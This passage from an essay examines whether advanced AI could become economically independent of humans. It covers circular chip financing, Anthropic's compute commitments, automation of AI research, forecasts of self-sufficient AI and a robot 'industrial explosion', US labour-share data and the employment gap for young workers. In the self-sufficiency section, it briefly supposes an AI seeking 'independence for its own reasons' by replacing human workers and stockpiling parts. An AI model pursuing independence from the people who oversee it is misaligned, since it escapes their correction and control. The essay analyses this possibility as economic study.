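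Critics call such arrangements circular. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, though no outside customer has paid anything. This resembles the closed loop of companies that Scott Alexander imagined, except that the chipmaker has to pay people and businesses outside the loop. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker has paid that sum to workers and other suppliers and received only shares in return. The shares are worth something only if the AI company eventually earns money elsewhere, so mutual funding can only postpone the need for outside customers.

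Anthropic will need a lot of paying customers to meet its commitments. The Tech Portal puts its commitments to buy and lease at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Four quarters of revenue like the last one would bring in $68 billion. Anthropic also has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can pay for now. But *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic can also leave some of its own contracts. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that it can cancel one with SpaceX from 2027 at 90 days' notice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that overestimating growth by a single year could bankrupt the company.

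### How much AI research AI does

AI companies also depend on their own researchers, and are trying to reduce that dependence. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. Anthropic also said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, but this doesn't imply an equally large gain in productivity. If writing code took 30 per cent of a researcher's time, automating all of it would make her only about 1.4 times as productive, because the rest of her job would be what Jones calls a weak link, limiting her total output.

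OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and choose the priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed human help. OpenAI wants a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

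In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues that AI can already automate a major part of this research. He cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. However, a 50 per cent success rate is low for unsupervised work. A project with five such tasks in a row would succeed about 3 per cent of the time if nobody corrected mistakes.

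There is little outside evidence, and it is less favorable. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 on agents given two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

Competition makes it hard for an AI company to keep employing human researchers as a precaution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Even if it succeeded completely, it would still need the miners, chip technicians and electricians.

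### When AI could do without people

To end that dependence, AI would need machines that can mine, build, power and repair everything they use, including themselves. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes this as a milestone, reached when an AI population could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she thinks this is plausible within five to ten years.

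In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with Cotra. He suggests that AI will take 50 years or longer to stop needing humans, and thinks it may never do so. Self-driving cars and robots have taken longer than many people expected. Cotra and Lee also disagree about unwritten skills, like those of the workers TSMC had to fly in from Taiwan, and about whether companies would profit from replacing everyone.

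Some human jobs could last for a very long time because replacing the workers isn't profitable enough, without giving anyone much bargaining power. Suppose a thousand technicians make a part that every data centre needs, and replacing them would cost $2 billion and save $100 million a year. Investors who could earn more than that 5 per cent return elsewhere would leave the technicians in place, perhaps for decades. But if the technicians went on strike, or an AI wanted independence for its own reasons, replacing them would be well worth $2 billion.

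AI could also become independent before it had automated every step. If it had stored a five-year supply of a part, it would have five years to learn to make that part. But an AI that suddenly lost its human workers before it had replacements might never recover, because its robots would wear out while it was still trying to rebuild supply chains that span dozens of countries.

### How fast a robot industry could grow

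In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought expect physical production to accelerate in three stages. At first AI directs human workers, which they think could raise output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Using today's physical technology, the whole system doubles about once a year. Eventually, tiny machines that build things from individual atoms and molecules might copy themselves in days or weeks.

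Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure for the middle stage in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder argues from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The idea is the same as in von Neumann's model. If mines, factories and robots worth $10 trillion produce $11 trillion of new equipment a year, and $1 trillion replaces what has worn out, the stock doubles in a year.

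At that rate, a million robots would become eight billion in 13 years. If the number doubled every week, it would take 13 weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the natural resources that could prevent it. Energy would be one of the first limits. Eight billion robots using an average of 500 watts each would need more electricity than the world generates today.

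The yearly estimate assumes that AI can do all the thinking, that robots can do all the manual work, and that nearly everything they make goes into further growth. If people or AIs consumed half of the new equipment each year, doubling would take 1.7 years. Construction delays would also slow growth. A new chip factory takes around three years to build. If all equipment took that long after purchase to start working, an industry that could otherwise double in a year would need about 2.4 years. That is still extraordinarily fast, so such delays weaken the estimate without overturning it. It would be a bigger problem if robots couldn't do an electrician's job, because growth would then depend on human electricians.

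80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* separates these physical processes from improvements in algorithms. Better algorithms could help produce further improvements within months, but other feedback loops may take five to 20 years. Davidson and MacAskill nevertheless think the case for a self-reinforcing process is stronger in industry than in software. One reason may be that a second robot factory produces as much as the first, while a second team of researchers may have only the harder discoveries left to make.

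One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* thinks the early stages could go faster if AI used living machines. Fruit flies can double their combined weight every one to three days without relying on global supply chains. The commenter imagines merging such creatures into larger "biorobots" that build ordinary factories. Flies show that very fast replication is physically possible, but they need food, and no one has yet made biorobots that can build factories.

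In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI would need people more than it does now. An electrician following instructions from a headset could do work that once took years of training, and every new data centre would increase demand for such workers. Their pay might rise quickly, but as in Restrepo's model, higher pay would also increase the incentive to replace them.

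## Labour-market data and expert forecasts

Wages make up a shrinking share of American income, though AI may already be benefiting electricians who build data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 53.0 per cent of output in the nonfarm business sector, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is the lowest labour share since the official series began in 1947.

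The exact labour share is uncertain. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics earlier put it at 52.8 per cent for the second quarter, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). If 53.0 per cent is now the record low, the bureau has presumably revised the second-quarter figure upwards, so a change of a few tenths of a point between quarters means little.

The Commerce Department calculates employees' share of national income by dividing their pay and benefits by all income earned in the country. The share was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. This measure counts none of self-employed people's income as pay, whereas the bureau estimates how much of it comes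 from their work.

Some of the money that doesn't go to workers goes to replacing equipment and paying taxes rather than to shareholders. The economist Ray Perryman, in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026), cites an estimate that replacing worn-out equipment takes nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income. Computers and software wear out quickly, so this cost grows as companies buy more of them. If a business adds $100 of value, pays $53 to its workers and spends $17 on replacing equipment, the workers get 53 per cent of the gross amount but 64 per cent of the amount left after replacement. Taxes take about another 10 cents. After subtracting both, Perryman finds that profits, interest and rents rose from about 17 per cent of income in 2000 to 22.6 per cent recently. This rise is about half as large as the fall in the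 bureau's labour share since 2001, when it was above 64 per cent.

Much of the fall in the US labour share followed the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, long before ChatGPT. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) mentions weaker unions and the loss of factory jobs to cheaper countries. The US share has dropped quickly again since the start of 2025, as one would expect if AI were replacing workers, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. The decline looks much slower worldwide. The International Labour Organization estimated that the global labour share fell from 53.0 per cent in 2014 to 52.4 per cent in 2024.

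American workers' hourly pay rose 1.0 per cent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose 2.1 per cent. The economic tie through wages has therefore weakened when measured as a share of output, but not yet as a source of income for the average worker.

### A 19 per cent gap for young workers

National averages can hide large changes in a small group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, look for such changes in records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

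Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had about 89 at the end and the others about 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore report that employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower relative to the others, compared with 15 per cent in data to July 2025.

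Employment of everyone aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only 1.9 per cent, so the 19 per cent figure doesn't mean that 19 per cent of young people lost their jobs. Employment at all ages rose by about 6 per cent. Experienced workers in exposed occupations did about as well as those in other occupations. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay hardly changed.

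The gap is widest in occupations where people use AI to carry out tasks for them. Where people use it mainly for assistance, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than skills learned on the job, like those of the technicians TSMC sent to Arizona. If so, the lack of a gap among older workers is only partly reassuring, because Catalini and colleagues warn that firms that stop hiring beginners will eventually run short of experts.

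Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the gap, and they report several reasons for doubt:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons. In a sample going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for education halves this to 9. The smaller figure could be too low, though, because AI may be replacing exactly what graduates learn at college.
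- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020. They have since fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed, and roughly 13 of those points only reversed the earlier boom.
- **The sample.** ADP's customers include too many large firms to represent the whole country. In a national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations grew by only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, which could be due to chance. The ADP figure for a comparable period is 13.2.

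The difference between the samples is probably the most serious of these problems, although a Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), finds a similar pattern in government records. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI. But hiring there dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it, so something else probably contributed.

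### Did remote work cause it?

Many jobs that a language model can partly do are desk jobs, which people can also do from home. Managers find it harder to train beginners remotely, so the spread of remote work could have reduced the hiring of young people even if AI had no effect.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, test this with 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they consider AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When they consider both together, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

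The Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a similar conclusion by comparing younger and older workers in the same occupations, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* (2026). Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 per cent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 per cent in 2022–2025, and the bank attributes 64 per cent of the rise to remote work. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earn less in occupations suited to remote work, but found no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

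Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree, since allowing for remote work reduces their 18-point estimate only to 15. They also find that young people's employment has grown more slowly in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they follow Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can with the ADP records, exposure to AI still predicts less junior hiring. They conclude that the disagreement probably comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements.

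It will be hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work by comparing occupations, because few occupations score high on one and low on the other. Firms that adopted remote work were also more likely to adopt AI later. European evidence doesn't help much yet. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that youth unemployment in the euro area was 15.1 per cent in early 2026, 0.6 percentage points above its 2023 average. It also quotes the European Central Bank as saying that the evidence doesn't allow it to blame either AI or remote work.

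### Graduates in the summer of 2026

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tests whether recent graduates faced an unusually weak job market in summer 2026, as would be expected if AI were shutting young people out of work. It uses the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate and covers 22- to 25-year-olds who have left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Fairlie and Wu compare June to August 2026 with the previous four summers, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people who have no degree.

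The survey shows no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. Including those who want a job but aren't actively looking adds nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but there is still no statistically significant increase over time. The survey could easily miss a small effect, however. Summer unemployment among recent graduates has varied between 6.3 and 7.8 per cent since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, so a half-point rise would be hard to notice.

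The result is also compatible with the 19 per cent gap. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a restaurant instead is outside the exposed occupations, but she isn't unemployed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York counted 42 per cent of recent graduates as underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, though underemployment among graduates was common long before ChatGPT. If AI moves people into worse jobs rather than unemployment, data on occupations and pay will show it first.

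Two other findings count against a large effect so far. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp, a financial software company, and Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. The firms that spent most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent in the two years after adopting it. But growing firms tend to buy more software and hire more people anyway, and some may have grown at the expense of rivals that then hired fewer.

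### Forecasts that assume different kinds of AI

The economists NPR interviewed disagree about how AI has affected jobs so far, but all of them expect a major change in employment and signed an open letter warning of a very large economic transformation. The heads of AI companies also disagree. Fairlie and Wu mention that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now than has happened.

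Forecasts of growth differ even more. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. At the top of that range, the economy would be about 1.6 per cent larger after ten years than it would be without AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic has suggested that AGI could plausibly bring growth of around 5 per cent a year. If growth would otherwise be 2 per cent, the economy would end up about a third larger after ten years.

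Acemoglu and Clark are forecasting the effects of different technologies. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate only about 5 per cent of the economy's tasks within the decade, while Clark was describing AI that can do most human work. An economist could accept both estimates and doubt that AGI will arrive soon. Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone expected the same AI, because economists also disagree about how much weak links, the tasks that remain hard to automate, would limit growth.

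Forecasts of when AI could do all human work depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date moved to 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be much closer. The forecasts also changed quickly, since a similar survey a year earlier had put the first date at 2060.

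Neither question covers what people would earn. Someone who expects machines to do every task by 2047 could still expect wages to be high if compute stays scarce, or below subsistence if land stays scarce.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates how the economy would differ if AI replaced people rather than assisting them. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never fully replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do any task at least as well as a person, and companies can make copies of it. Sytsma runs a growth model for 2025 to 2045 many times, varying uncertain quantities such as how much compute an AI worker needs. He presents the two scenarios as opposite extremes, not as predictions.

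On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World. The median difference is 2.6 points, because a few runs with explosive growth raise the average. A 2.6-point gap every year would make Agent World's economy about two thirds larger by 2045. Sytsma's own figures for the average difference in size are much higher, between three and nearly four times, and some runs produce an economy thousands of times larger or more. Tool World grows faster in about 2 per cent of runs, because the AI agents are inefficient and have little compute.

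Most of the difference follows from the definitions, because the supply of human workers and researchers limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. Partial replacement also brings much smaller gains than nearly complete replacement. When AI agents make up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, Agent World's growth advantage reaches 25 percentage points or more by 2045.

The simulation is useful mainly for estimating the cost of keeping people necessary. Sytsma calculates that Tool World would need other benefits, such as greater safety or a fairer distribution of income, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for its slower growth. A government that limited AI to assisting people would be asking voters and companies to give up faster growth, while other countries might not impose the same limit. But Agent World's advantage is an upper estimate, because the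 model assumes that AI is safe and that the transition costs nothing. The model also leaves out who receives the income, so most people could be poorer in Agent World than in Tool World despite the larger economy.

### Early signs of separation

These data describe what happens to workers when people own the AI and mostly use it to serve other people. They don't cover ASI, which doesn't exist yet. Even a very low labour share of income wouldn't amount to economic separation if people still received the profits.

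The table lists some findings that would be more worrying than a fall in the labour share alone.

| What to watch | Situation in 2026 | Possible early sign of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Real hourly pay in the United States | Up 1.0% in a year | Falls for years while output grows quickly |
| Experienced workers in exposed occupations | Employment at ages 35 to 49 up about 10% since late 2022 in the ADP sample | Firms replace them, and they can't find comparable work |
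| Customers of AI producers | Probably mostly people and firms that serve them | AI producers earn more and more of their revenue from one another |
| Owners of AI producers | People, directly or through funds and companies | Income builds up in companies or foundations that no person controls or benefits from |

The first two rows would show that AI needs human work less, which could happen decades before separation or without it. The last two are closer to what separation means. However, while governments publish labour statistics every month, they publish hardly any data on who ultimately buys AI output or benefits from it.

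A recession would test whether AI still depends on human customers. If AI producers lost sales when households sharply cut their spending, then it does. If AI sales kept growing, firms might only be buying AI to cut costs, as in Citrini's forecast. But if the growth came from AI producers building mines, power stations and chip factories for one another, and it continued for years while people stayed poor, that would be strong evidence that the economic tie was breaking.
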